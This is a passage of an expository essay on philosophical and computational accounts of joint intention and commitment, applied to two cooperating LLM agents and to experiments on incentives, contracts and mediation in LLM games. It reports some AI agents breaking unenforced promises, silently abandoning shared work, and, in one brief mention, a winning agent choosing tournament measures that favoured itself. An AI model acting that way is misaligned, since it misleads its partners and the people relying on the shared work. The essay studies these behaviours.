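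Roth argues that a personal intention does not create such a commitment. In his example, Mark wants $10 from Roth, and Roth privately intends to hand it over. If Roth fails to, he lets himself down, but Mark has no special entitlement to complain. The same is true if Roth intended to act in accordance with Mark's intention, because he was still deciding for himself to go along with it. This counts against using Bratman's interlocking condition to explain what Jack owes Sue.

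Making the intentions conditional on each other does not help. Someone who intends to go cycling if it is sunny does not thereby owe it to anyone to go. And if Bob is committed to walking only if Sue is, and she only if he is, Bob can change his mind without violating his commitment, because Sue's commitment then lapses and the condition on his own no longer holds. Bratman's account avoids this second problem, since each of his walkers intends unconditionally that they walk, and the interdependence concerns how long that intention lasts. Rachar defends the conditional approach by specifying what properties such intentions need to be genuine commitments.

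Bratman can accept that intentions alone do not create obligations to others, because he gets the obligations from moral principles such as Scanlon's. Roth replies that Scanlon's principle covers too little. Friends who trust each other may neither want nor give any assurance, yet Sue could still complain if Jack strode ahead. He also finds the principle too strict because, unlike Gilbert, he thinks a participant may sometimes withdraw without permission. Finally, consent does not guarantee a workable plan. If you let a fellow house painter go off to buy special brushes, knowing that they won't work well and that the shop is closed, he has your consent, but something has gone wrong with the joint activity. Bratman can explain this last case by saying that the painters' plans no longer mesh.

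Butterfill's lecture *Joint Action* sets out the objection step by step and concludes that it fails as it stands. The objection assumes that an account of acting together must explain where contralateral commitments come from. If these commitments only tend to accompany acting together, general moral and social facts can explain them instead. The case of the trusting friends is still difficult for Bratman. He would have to find another moral principle that protects Sue, or say that she has reason to be surprised but not to complain.

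### Searle's business-school graduates

John Searle objects that matching personal intentions do not amount to a collective one. He imagines business-school graduates who have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, which says that people benefit society by pursuing their own interests. Each intends to help humanity in this way, without reference to anyone else, and knows that the others intend the same. They know they have a common aim, but they are not acting together.

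The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Searle was criticising an analysis by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller. On their view, each member of a group must intend to do their part, believe that the conditions for success hold, and believe that the members mutually believe this. Searle thought that this left out cooperation, and that writing cooperation into the intentions would presuppose what the analysis was meant to explain. He concluded that collective intentions are a basic kind of attitude, different from the intentions people have when they act alone.

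The graduates do not meet Bratman's conditions. None of them intends that they all help humanity by way of one another's intentions, and none would change a business plan to make it mesh with a classmate's. If one gave up business, the rest would carry on. Bratman's conditions describe the cooperation missing here without using the idea of acting together, so the example defeats a simpler account than his.

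Searle's own view faces a difficulty because he allows a person to have a collective intention even if the partner is hallucinated. Ludwig imagines inmates of three separate institutions, each of whom dreams that an angel has ordered them to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with unknown partners. They escape and, by coincidence, set off their explosives at about the same time. Each seems to have the kind of intention Searle describes, but they do not intentionally destroy the bridge together. Bratman notes that he and Gilbert both think acting together requires practical relations between the participants, which are not established just by each person having a collective intention.

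### What an AI agent would need, and what behaviour can reveal

To share an intention in Bratman's sense, an LLM agent would have to be a planner that keeps to a goal over many steps, works out the means and rejects options that conflict with the goal. It would also need to keep track of its partner's intentions, but it would not have to feel any obligation.

An AI agent also wouldn't have to think about Bratman's conditions explicitly. Bratman says that people may consciously intend only that "we do this together", and that the rest are dispositions, such as reacting with "oh darn it!" after failing to support a partner. He also allows that different psychological mechanisms could serve the same function. Ludwig, like Searle, sets a stricter test for having intentions at all, holding that a mental state must either be conscious or be a disposition to produce conscious states, among other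 things.

Many of these dispositions show up when circumstances change, so an experimenter could look for them by interfering with the task.

| Condition | What the experimenter changes | What A should do |
|---|---|---|
| Intending that both add the format | B gets stuck on the saving code | Help, if helping costs little |
| Interlocking | A gains the power to rewrite B's instructions | Leave them alone and ask B |
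| Mesh and responsiveness | B chooses a file layout that conflicts with A's | Adapt or negotiate, without tricking B |
| Persistence interdependence | A learns that B has given up, or that B is still working | Stop in the first case and continue in the second |
| Common knowledge | B's reply fails to arrive | Check before relying on B |

Researchers have borrowed Bratman's conditions for a study of negotiation between LLM agents. As with the markers, no single row is conclusive. For example, A might leave B's instructions alone only because of a security rule. Common knowledge is especially hard to verify, since message logs record what each agent received but not what it believed the other knew. Agents that fail a test may still share an intention, because the conditions are only meant to be sufficient. The conditions also don't require an agent that gives up to tell its partner, whereas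 formal definitions of joint goals for software agents do.

An experimenter could test the dispute with Gilbert more directly by having the agents agree at the start that neither owes the other anything and that either may stop at any time. If they still fit their code together and help each other, their plans are enough to produce the cooperation. Gilbert could reply, as she does about Bratman's singers, that the agents have only set aside obligations they would otherwise have had. If the cooperation fails, it probably depended on the obligations, as Bratman accepts it sometimes does.

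## Joint goals written into software agents

Bratman's conditions allow an agent to give up on a shared plan without telling its partner. Computer scientists who wanted software agents to work in teams had to address this, because a program may wait forever for a partner that has silently stopped. They defined a joint commitment as a state with rules for entering, keeping and leaving it. On this functional view, a machine that follows the rules has a joint commitment, whether or not it feels bound or understands obligation.

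### Two drivers in a convoy

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes two drivers, one following the other until he knows his way home. Both intend this, and each knows that the other will do his part as long as he does his own. Then the leader realises that he does not know where the follower lives. He has to give up the intention, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. Likewise, the follower may recognise a street and pull over to enjoy the scenery.

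The arrangement can fail even if both drivers are considerate and neither makes such a discovery. If the leader takes an odd turn, the follower may think the leader is lost and make other plans. If the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may assume the follower now knows the way, and drive on. A follower who foresees this may be afraid to stop. The drivers need a rule that each must signal before leaving, so that each can take silence to mean the convoy is still on.

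### The joint persistent goal

Levesque and colleagues build their definition from the single-agent case. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if it believes *p* is not yet true, wants *p* to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that its reason for pursuing *p* (called *q*) no longer holds.

The obvious way to extend this to two agents is to replace belief with mutual belief, but then neither agent may drop the goal until both know that it is time to. If B alone discovers that *p* is impossible, B cannot rationally go on pursuing it. The definition therefore asks for something less than a goal, which Levesque and colleagues call a weak goal. B has *p* as a weak goal, relative to A, in any of three cases:

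- B does not believe that *p* is true, and wants it to become true.
- B believes that *p* is true, and wants A and B to believe this mutually.
- B believes that *p* will never be true, and wants A and B to believe this mutually.

A and B then have a joint persistent goal *p*, relative to *q*, if they meet three conditions:

1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want *p* to become true.
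3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* no longer holds, they continue to mutually believe that each has *p* at least as a weak goal.

The clause *q* covers goals that have become pointless. Under the 1990 definition, an agent that privately learns that *q* has failed must keep pursuing *p* until both agents know, so it has to tell its partner before it can stop. A course note on MIT OpenCourseWare reports that Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, likewise want team members to tell each other when an activity is over, whether they have succeeded, cannot succeed or no longer have a reason to continue.

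Levesque and colleagues prove that a joint persistent goal gives each agent its own persistent goal to achieve the whole of *p*. If one agent privately learns that *p* is true or impossible, it replaces that individual goal with the goal of letting the other know. Strictly speaking, the joint goal has then ended, but the duty to inform remains. They think this explains why contracts usually specify something concrete to deliver, since a party must be able to show the other that it has done what it agreed to.

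### The definition applied to agents A and B

Let *p* be that the program can both open and save files in the new format, and let *q* be that both companies want this. Suppose B finds out that the format's owner doesn't allow other software to write such files. B may stop work on the saving code, but it must tell A. If A discovers that an older part of the program can already save the files, A must tell B. If B's company loses the only customer who wanted the format, B must tell A before it moves on. If A hears nothing from B for an hour, it may not assume that B has given up and then give up too. It must keep the goal until both know that the goal has been achieved, is impossible or is no longer wanted.

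In the original story, B switched to another task while the format was still unfinished, possible and wanted. The definition doesn't allow B to leave under those conditions. But a joint persistent goal lasts, by definition, until one of the permitted endings, so if B dropped the goal early, the two agents never had one, rather than having one that B broke. Gilbert would say that B is violating a commitment that still exists, so A has grounds for complaint.

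Some of the markers follow from the definition. A will keep working after its own company has what it needs, because its goal is the whole of *p*. For the same reason, it will want to get B going again if B stops. Levesque and colleagues also expect an agent to redo its own part if its partner is having trouble. Neither agent will knowingly make the other's part impossible, so B would not change how it stores dates if that would break A's code, even though they never discussed dates.

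An agent that finds the joint goal impossible only has to notify the others, so it does not need their permission to stop. This matches what most of Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's participants expected of people acting together. The agents could write a procedure for asking permission into *q*, for example by making the goal depend on their not having agreed to stop.

Agents need further rules for protest and repair. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) proposes some for Rackham, a robot that guided museum visitors from 2002 to 2005. If a visitor stopped following, the robot would halt, look back and ask whether everything was all right. If the robot went too fast and the visitor called "Wait for me!", it would apologise and slow down. The researchers had not yet programmed these rules, and in the museum Rackham had used commitments mostly to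 set up a tour.

### Helicopter teams and STEAM

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes how a team of software agents failed without such rules. The agents piloted simulated attack helicopters, and their developers had programmed their coordination case by case. During demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996, one commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. On another mission, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the other pilots waited indefinitely for its report. The developers could add a rule after each failure, but new ones kept appearing as the missions became more complex.

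Tambe built STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules based on joint persistent goals, and used it to run two kinds of helicopter team, one with up to sixteen pilots, and a simulated soccer team. Under these rules, a commander that ends an engagement is committed to telling its company.

The duty to inform doesn't help in the scout's case, since a pilot that has crashed can't report anything. Levesque and colleagues set such cases aside by assuming that agents can always bring about mutual belief. STEAM adds rules for monitoring teammates and for giving a lost pilot's job to another. It also has pilots weigh the burden and risk of sending a message against the confusion that silence might cause, so they sometimes omit messages that the theory requires.

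### Singh's commitments between debtor and creditor

The computer scientist Munindar Singh thinks it is a mistake to build commitments out of beliefs and goals. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats is committed to every passenger, but it cannot have the goal of seating them all. In another of his examples, Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, perhaps only to keep her from buying one elsewhere. Even if Alessia suspects this, Bianca is still committed, and Alessia can file a complaint if the camera never comes.

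Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, also argues that mutual belief is too fragile to base commitments on. Alessia and Bianca's mutual belief that Alessia expects the camera ends if Alessia doubts it even at the hundredth level of "she believes that I believe", but Bianca still has to send the camera. Agents also generally cannot create mutual belief by exchanging messages if those messages can take any length of time to arrive. According to Singh, AI researchers avoided this problem by assuming, often tacitly, that a single message was enough to create mutual belief.

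Singh's alternative is to treat a commitment as a public relation between parties. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) lists a debtor, a creditor, a condition that would discharge the commitment, and a group whose norms apply and which can settle disputes. A later form, C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), means that the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. If A is to deliver first, B's commitment is C(B, A, A delivers the opening code, B delivers the saving code). The parties can change such a commitment.

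| Operation | Who can perform it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | B replies "Agreed" |
| Detach | Whoever makes the antecedent true | A delivers the opening code, so B now owes the saving code outright |
| Discharge | The debtor, by doing what it owes | B delivers the saving code |
| Release | The creditor or the group | A tells B that it no longer needs the code |
| Cancel | The debtor, within the group's rules | B announces that it will not write the code |
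| Delegate | The old or new debtor, or the group | A third agent takes over B's half |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | A passes its claim on the code to another agent |

According to Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, the first debtor remains ultimately responsible after a delegation, so A could still turn to B if the third agent failed.

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* arranges these operations into a life cycle. A new commitment is conditional, and it expires if the antecedent fails. It ends if B cancels while it is still conditional, but is violated if B cancels after A has delivered. Singh's model can therefore describe B's lapse as a breach, which the joint persistent goal cannot do. If B says nothing, Singh's model would need a deadline to identify a breach, because B could otherwise always claim that the code was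 still coming.

### How a one-way commitment differs from a joint one

In Singh's account, each commitment is from one agent to another, so a pair of them works like an exchange of promises. Suppose A commits to deliver if B does, and B commits to deliver if A does. If neither delivers, neither condition is ever met, so neither agent has violated its commitment, whereas both would have violated a joint commitment.

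Singh brings the two ideas closer by letting the team itself be a party. B would owe the saving code to the team of A and B, and the team would owe its members support in return. If the team's rules let it release a member only when both agents agree, neither A nor B can end B's commitment alone, much as Gilbert requires. The members don't need mutual beliefs, and in a large team they may not know who the others are. But each member still has its own commitment, whereas on Gilbert's account they would share a single one.

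### Inferring what "we" intend

These rules apply once the agents have a goal. If several goals are equally good and the agents can't speak, they first have to settle on one. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, gave this problem to eleven teams of three students. Each student steered a disc on a screen and tried to touch computer-controlled "stags". The stags were faster than the hunters, so teammates had to keep chasing the same one. The team scored a point when any member touched a stag. Each team played 20 rounds with one stag, 20 with two and 20 with four.

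Tang and colleagues compared the students with two computer models. The first, Imagined "We", takes up Gilbert's idea that people who are jointly committed act as a single body. Each simulated hunter imagines that one agent, "We", controls all three hunters, and tries to work out which stag "We" is after. It repeats three steps:

1. It picks a stag at random, favouring those that it thinks "We" is more likely to be chasing.
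2. It works out how all three hunters should move to catch that stag, and makes its own move.
3. It watches what all three actually do and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule: P(stag | moves) ∝ P(moves | stag) × P(stag).

For example, suppose a hunter starts out thinking that two stags are equally likely targets. If the moves it sees are three times as likely in a hunt for the left stag as in a hunt for the right one, it raises the left stag's probability to 3/4. The three hunters may start with different guesses, but they all see the same moves, so their guesses tend to converge.

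The second model, Reward Sharing, has no representation of "We". Its hunters learn by trial and error, and all receive the same reward whenever one of them touches a stag. With only one stag, the two models are identical, because Imagined "We" uses the chasing skills that the reward-sharing hunters learned when trained on one stag.

| Team | Points as the number of stags rose | Test | Effect size (partial η²) |
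|---|---|---|---|
| People | Higher with four than with one or two | F(2, 30) = 6.58, p < .01 | 0.31 |
| Imagined "We" | No significant change | F(2, 30) = 1.15, p = .331 | 0.07 |
| Reward Sharing | Fell at each step | F(2, 30) = 87.79, p < .01 | 0.86 |

People also made the largest share of long touches, which suggest that the hunters had cornered the stag. Imagined "We" came second and Reward Sharing last. With two stags, people concentrated on one target less than Imagined "We" but more than Reward Sharing. With four, people and Imagined "We" did not differ significantly (p = .24). The paper is inconsistent about Reward Sharing with four stags. Its statistics show those teams as the most concentrated, but its discussion describes them as the least consistent.

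Tang and colleagues then replaced one person in the recorded games with a simulated hunter. The Imagined "We" hunter matched the original team's choice of targets better than the reward-sharing hunter, although the recorded players could not react to either. In a later version of the study, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We” (2025)*, the models played live with people, and Imagined "We" hunters could cooperate with them. According to the project page for *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting*, teams with more reward-sharing hunters performed worse, and the people in them had a worse experience of the teamwork.

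The results show that treating the team as one agent helps its members settle on a target without talking. They are weaker evidence that people felt jointly committed. All three players shared every point, so nobody could gain by deserting, and the experiment did not test whether players would protest if someone left or ask permission before leaving. Bratman's theory could also explain the convergence, since the agents it describes try to make their plans fit together. The simulated hunters choose a target again at every step and have no obligation to tell anyone when they change it.

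The comparison with Reward Sharing has a weakness too. Imagined "We" reused skills learned with one stag, while the reward-sharing hunters learned the harder versions of the game from scratch. Some of the same researchers had also found that sharing rewards can harm a hunt (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2022, *Sharing rewards undermines coordinated hunting*). A model that rewarded hunters differently might have done better against Imagined "We".

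### Why an agent would follow the rules

Defining joint commitment does not give an agent a reason to keep a joint commitment. Levesque and colleagues argue that keeping one is rational, because an agent that carries on knows that its partner will tell it if the work becomes futile. If both agents quit at the first doubt, the project collapses. They compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the running example that comparison weakens their argument, because B's company still does best if B alone stops. The argument therefore gives both agents a reason to want a joint commitment, but gives B no reason to keep it. They also concede that their theory offers no way to recognise deception, and that no joint commitment can form if either agent is suspicious.

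Singh considers the demand for a guarantee misguided, because agents don't behave any better when their designers leave commitments unstated. If the designers state them, everyone can tell what counts as compliance, and a marketplace such as eBay can penalise a seller who fails to deliver. A programmer who controls every agent could make violations impossible, which Singh calls regimentation, but would then have little need for commitments. Since A and B belong to different companies, neither company can program both agents. This is a fair defence of the definition, but the motive to keep a commitment then has to come from outside the definition, such as from penalties or concern for reputation.

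### Adding commitments to LLM agents

Another objection is that nobody builds LLM agents on these rules. Tambe's pilots had explicit team goals and rules that referred to them. A language model generates text, and it may write "I'll tell you if I stop" and then stop without telling you. Developers can put the rules into the software around the model instead. Singh's commitments suit this purpose better than joint persistent goals, because a program can record what an agent has said and delivered without finding out what it believes.

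Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, do this for pairs of LLM agents in the video game Minecraft. Each agent has information that the other lacks. For example, one sees an order for a crafting table, while the other sees which of them is supposed to make it. The first agent sends a proposal that lists its own steps and the steps it wants its partner to take. Fixed software checks that the two agents' steps fit together. If they do, it creates two commitments:

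1. C(sender, receiver, true, delivery): the sender owes the receiver the materials, whatever happens.
2. C(receiver, sender, delivery, result): once the receiver has the materials, it owes the sender the finished work.

Because the first commitment is unconditional, at least one agent is at fault if neither acts. The software checks the receiver's inventory to verify the delivery and later checks that the finished product is where it should be.

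GenCoord mainly saved time. With a small model trained for the task, agents succeeded in all 128 test cases using either GenCoord's compact language or ordinary dialogue, but GenCoord cut the median time to reach a commitment from 7.13 to 2.27 seconds. With a larger DeepSeek model, agents succeeded in all 768 trials with GenCoord and in 766 with dialogue. The experiment is therefore no evidence that these agents needed explicit commitments to cooperate. Committing to several steps at once instead of one did help on unfamiliar kinds of task, raising the success rate from 91.3% to 98.1%.

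Zhu and colleagues also found that agents can keep their commitments while doing the wrong task. In one test, they gave the agents misleading feedback about who should do the crafting. The agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled all of them, but did not complete the original task in any of the 480 trials.

GenCoord does not test whether an LLM agent would keep a commitment it had reason to break. The agents have no competing interests, and once they commit, the software turns the commitment into game actions and runs them. This is close to what Singh calls regimentation. The tests also used only two agents, reliable messages and a world that did not change on its own, so the agents rarely had reason to seek release from a commitment.

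*Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) proposes a system for organisations in which people and AI agents work together. Agents hold tokens that represent obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and can pass an obligation to another agent only if the transfer remains traceable. If B handed its half of the file format to a third agent under this system, A's company could trace the obligation back to B and then to the company responsible for B.

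## The view that incentives and enforceable agreements are enough

On the incentives view, penalties and reputations, which Singh leaves outside his definition of a commitment, can be enough to secure cooperation. If the rules A and B operate under make writing the code the better choice for each company, both agents will write their halves, whether or not either owes the other anything. People can then get agents to cooperate without settling what a language model can intend or owe.

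The case for this view is strongest when agents have different principals. A company cannot instill moral values in another company's agent, and the other company may not want its agent to have them. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that an agent with access to its owner's bank account should not accept a bad deal just because the other side asked politely. Tewolde writes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the operator of a platform where agents trade may have little control over the agents' goals but can design the rules of their interaction.

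### Three ways to make writing the code pay

In the running example, each company gets 3 if both agents write their halves and 1 if neither does. If only one agent drops out, its company gets 5 and the other company gets 0.

Suppose the companies may have more formats to add, and after each job there is a probability *p* of another with the same payoffs. A writes its half every time until B drops one, and after that A never writes again. This permanent-punishment strategy is called grim trigger. If B follows it too, B's company gets 3 per job, or 3/(1 − *p*) on average over the whole relationship. If B drops its half today, its company gets 5 now and 1 in every later job. Cooperating is at least as good if:

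3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*)

3 ≥ 5(1 − *p*) + *p*

*p* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At *p* = 0.8, for instance, cooperating is worth 15 to B's company and defecting is worth 9. The threat is also credible, because once either agent has permanently stopped writing, the other's best response is to stop too.

The agents must not know which job is the last. If they know that it is the tenth, neither has a reason to write then, so neither has anything to lose by dropping the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier job. Faults are also a problem, because A may be unable to tell a fault in B from a defection, and under grim trigger one fault ends the cooperation. An alternative, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if two such players sometimes err, each error sets off a long series of retaliations,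 and in the long run they average only (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 per round. A more forgiving version, which with these payoffs overlooks a third of the partner's defections, does much better when errors are rare.

A contract can work even if the companies will never deal with each other again. Suppose they sign one under which a company whose agent drops its half, while the other agent writes, pays the other company an amount *t*. If A writes, B's company gets 3 when B writes and 5 − *t* when B does not, so writing is better if *t* is above 2. If A drops its half, B's company gets *t* when B writes and 1 when it does not, so writing is better if *t* is above 1. An enforced transfer above 2 therefore makes writing the best choice whatever the other agent does. With *t* = 3, the payoffs to A's and B's companies become:

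| | B writes its half | B drops its half |
|---|---|---|
| A writes its half | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| A drops its half | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Language models could already do this kind of calculation in 2024. *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 agents the option of enforced transfers. In one example of the reasoning, a breach would bring in $30 but incur a $15 penalty, leaving $15, which is less than the $20 from complying.

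A mediator can also change the incentives without moving any money. Each company may delegate its decision to the mediator, a program with a published rule. If both delegate, the mediator has both halves written, and if only one does, it drops that company's half. If A's company delegates, B's company gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. If A's company does not delegate, B's company loses nothing by delegating, because the mediator drops B's half, which is what B would have done anyway.

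### How six language models used these mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues prove that, among rational players, repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each sustain any outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The strategies that sustain the preferred outcome form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by departing from its strategy at any point in the game. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round. Reputation also needs records that cover a partner's earlier partners, so that others can tell a player who punished a defector from one who defected without cause.

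The experiments covered four games. The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, where the repetition threshold is again 0.5. In the other three, two sellers undercut each other's prices, an investor had to trust a business partner, and three players chose whether to pay into a common pot. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and tested every combination of models, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

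Under repetition and reputation, each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design and the agents voted on the proposals. The winning contract took effect only if every player signed it, but each player decided for itself whether to delegate to the winning mediator. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

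| Mechanism | Score with equal shares of each model | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's own record | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation, also showing earlier partners' records | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. With one, the models mostly justified their choices by citing their own payoffs and what rational opponents would do, and hardly ever mentioned conforming to social norms. This is what the incentives view predicts, but the models had been told to be selfish.

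The scores also show that agents can cooperate much less in practice than theorems show is possible. Repetition secured 77% of the possible gain in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma but only 33% in the three-player game. Reputation did worst, and showing agents more of the history made it slightly less effective. Agents cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record.

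To simulate selection, the researchers started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of those that earned more. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o died out, and the little cooperation there was disappeared with it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the population ended up cooperating almost completely. No model learned during this process. The simulation shows that models that use a mechanism well can displace those that do not, if enough of them are present at the start.

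The ranking of mechanisms may not carry over to other settings either. In the simulated market of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), mediation kept its advantage but contracting collapsed, because making a contract took several stages and delegating to a mediator took a single action. Trade volume was 8,330 under mediation and 2,717 under contracting.

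### Contracts in a board game

The games above give each player a single choice per round. Wyse and colleagues studied contracts in CT-Bench, a longer game in which one player often has to help the other before getting anything back. Two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. Each also has two green chips, for the start and goal squares. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who does not reach it gets nothing.

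In the main version, the players cannot swap chips. They can make "Pay-for-Partner" deals, in which each promises to pay for some of the other's later moves, but nothing enforces these promises. Six models, most of them smaller or older than those in the previous experiment, each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. Without contracts, 32% of the promised payments failed on average. The rate was 1% for Haiku 4.5, 13% for LLaMA Maverick, 23% for GPT-4.1, 39% for Qwen-3-235B, 53% for LLaMA Scout and 94% for Qwen-3-30B. The researchers call this the defection rate, but it includes cases where a player had run out of the right chips.

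Before the first move, the players could also negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- In a programmed trading contract, they agree who will pay for which squares. A program transfers the chips when a player moves there, and a player who cannot pay scores zero.
- In a natural-language trading contract, they negotiate over the same things, but no one turns the agreement into code. At every move, a separate language model reads the negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
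- In a points contract, a player promises up to 20 of its own points to the other if it reaches the goal, and a program transfers them at the end.

| Contract | Both players reached the goal | Share of the highest possible joint score | Pay-for-Partner payments that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 77% | 32% |
| Programmed trading | 79% | 89% | 29% |
| Natural-language trading | 57% | 75% | 33% |
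| Points | 62% | 78% | 30% |

Programmed trading helped most. The last column suggests that it did so by replacing promises with automatic transfers, not by making players more reliable. Under it, players made 38% fewer Pay-for-Partner deals but broke the remaining ones about as often as before.

The effect of contracts depended on the board. On 20 boards, each player could reach the goal alone, and pairs scored well under every type of contract. On another 20, each player needed two chips from the other, and both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with programmed trading and 46% with natural-language trading.

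On the remaining 40 boards, only one player needed help. Programmed trading raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The contract worked, but the incentives view has trouble explaining why the stronger player signed it, since a selfish player has no reason to sign a contract that brings it nothing. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models missed better routes that a contract could make possible and settled for balanced terms. Without a contract, no game on these boards ended with both players doing better than they could have done alone. This happened in 6% of games with programmed trading and 10% with points contracts.

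On some boards, one player controls the squares next to the goal. Once its own route is safe, that player may no longer need its partner, and every chip it keeps is worth 5 points. At those squares, these players defected 30% of the time without a contract and 21% of the time with a points contract, which rewards them for their partner's success. So even without a contract, they usually kept the deal when they seemed to have little to gain from doing so. Either the models miscalculated or something other than the payoffs influenced them.

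### When cooperating pays only if the other agent cooperates

Making cooperation an equilibrium does not ensure that agents will choose it. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, illustrates this with a story from Rousseau in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. Hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. Stag is worth 4 to each if both hunt it, and 0 to a hunter who hunts it alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone, but so is both hunting hare. Stag is the better choice only for a hunter who thinks the other is more than 75% likely to hunt it too.

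A and B are in this position in the earlier variant where neither half adds value alone. Each agent gets 3 if both write, −4 if it writes alone and 1 if it doesn't write. Writing is worth the risk only if the chance that the other agent will write is at least 5/7, or about 71%.

Skyrms also shows that repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Applied to the original payoffs in the running example, with a 0.6 chance of another job, his method gives these totals for a choice between grim trigger and always dropping out:

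| | B plays grim trigger | B always drops out |
|---|---|---|
| A plays grim trigger | 7.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 6.5 |
| A always drops out | 6.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

The chance of another job is above the 0.5 threshold, so two agents that both play grim trigger have no reason to stop cooperating. But if A thinks B is equally likely to choose either strategy, both of A's options are worth 4.5, so A should cooperate only if it thinks B probably will too.

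Talking beforehand may not be enough to convince A that B will cooperate. If A believes B's promise to cooperate, B gets 7.5 by keeping it and 6.5 by dropping out, so B does best to keep it. But an agent that meant to drop out would make the same promise, because it gets 6.5 if A believes it and 2.5 if A does not. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is self-committing but not self-signaling. A joint commitment could help by giving A a reason to expect B to cooperate, if A thinks B takes such commitments seriously.

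Defenders of the incentives view can offer other ways to build that confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that rational players have no difficulty with a Stag Hunt if one moves first and the other sees the move, so A could finish its half and show B the code. Skyrms describes a model in which agents learn from experience whom to deal with. Stag hunters come to hunt with each other and prosper, and if agents change partners faster than they change strategies, hare hunters gradually start to imitate them. If partners instead meet at random, a population made up almost entirely of hare hunters stays that way. This is also why the selection results above depend on which models were there at the start.

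Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that universal defection remains an equilibrium under every one of their mechanisms. With contracts, this includes an equilibrium in which everybody refuses the contract. Something similar happened in a game run by Yan and colleagues, where one agent rejected the proposed contracts and stopped contributing to a common fund, others copied it, and the group gave up on contracts. Language models do not always cooperate in a plain Stag Hunt either. In one that Tewolde and colleagues included as a check, the models averaged 3.67 out of 5 points without a mechanism, 4.79 with repetition and 4.33 with contracts.

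Agents may also disagree about how to cooperate. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* notes that a repeated dilemma usually has many efficient equilibria that favour different players. If A will punish B forever unless B also writes all the tests, and B will punish A forever unless they share the tests, both may end up with nothing. In CT-Bench, the player who opened negotiations secured about 60% of the points being negotiated, even on boards where neither player had an advantage. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which rival agents settled a dispute by holding a performance tournament. The losers stood down, but the winner had chosen measures that favoured itself.

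On Gilbert's account, a joint commitment would bind both parties to terms once they have settled on them. It doesn't show them which terms are fair, so it doesn't solve this problem by itself.

### What the contract does not mention

A contract changes the payoffs only for the actions it names. If A and B's contract says that B must deliver code that saves files, B's company can avoid the penalty by delivering code that saves them so slowly that nobody will use it. The contract also gives B no reason to keep using the date format A has been relying on, because neither agent thought to include that format in the contract.

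In CT-Bench, such gaps did more harm when contracts were written in natural language. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both natural-language and programmed trading contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the players still had to make further deals. They agreed on 1.4 further deals per game under a programmed contract, but only 0.7 under a natural-language one. Players with natural-language contracts treated an incomplete agreement as if it covered everything. When they turned down a deal, they cited the contract as their reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under a programmed contract. The model that interpreted the agreements made only three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves, so its errors don't explain the difference.

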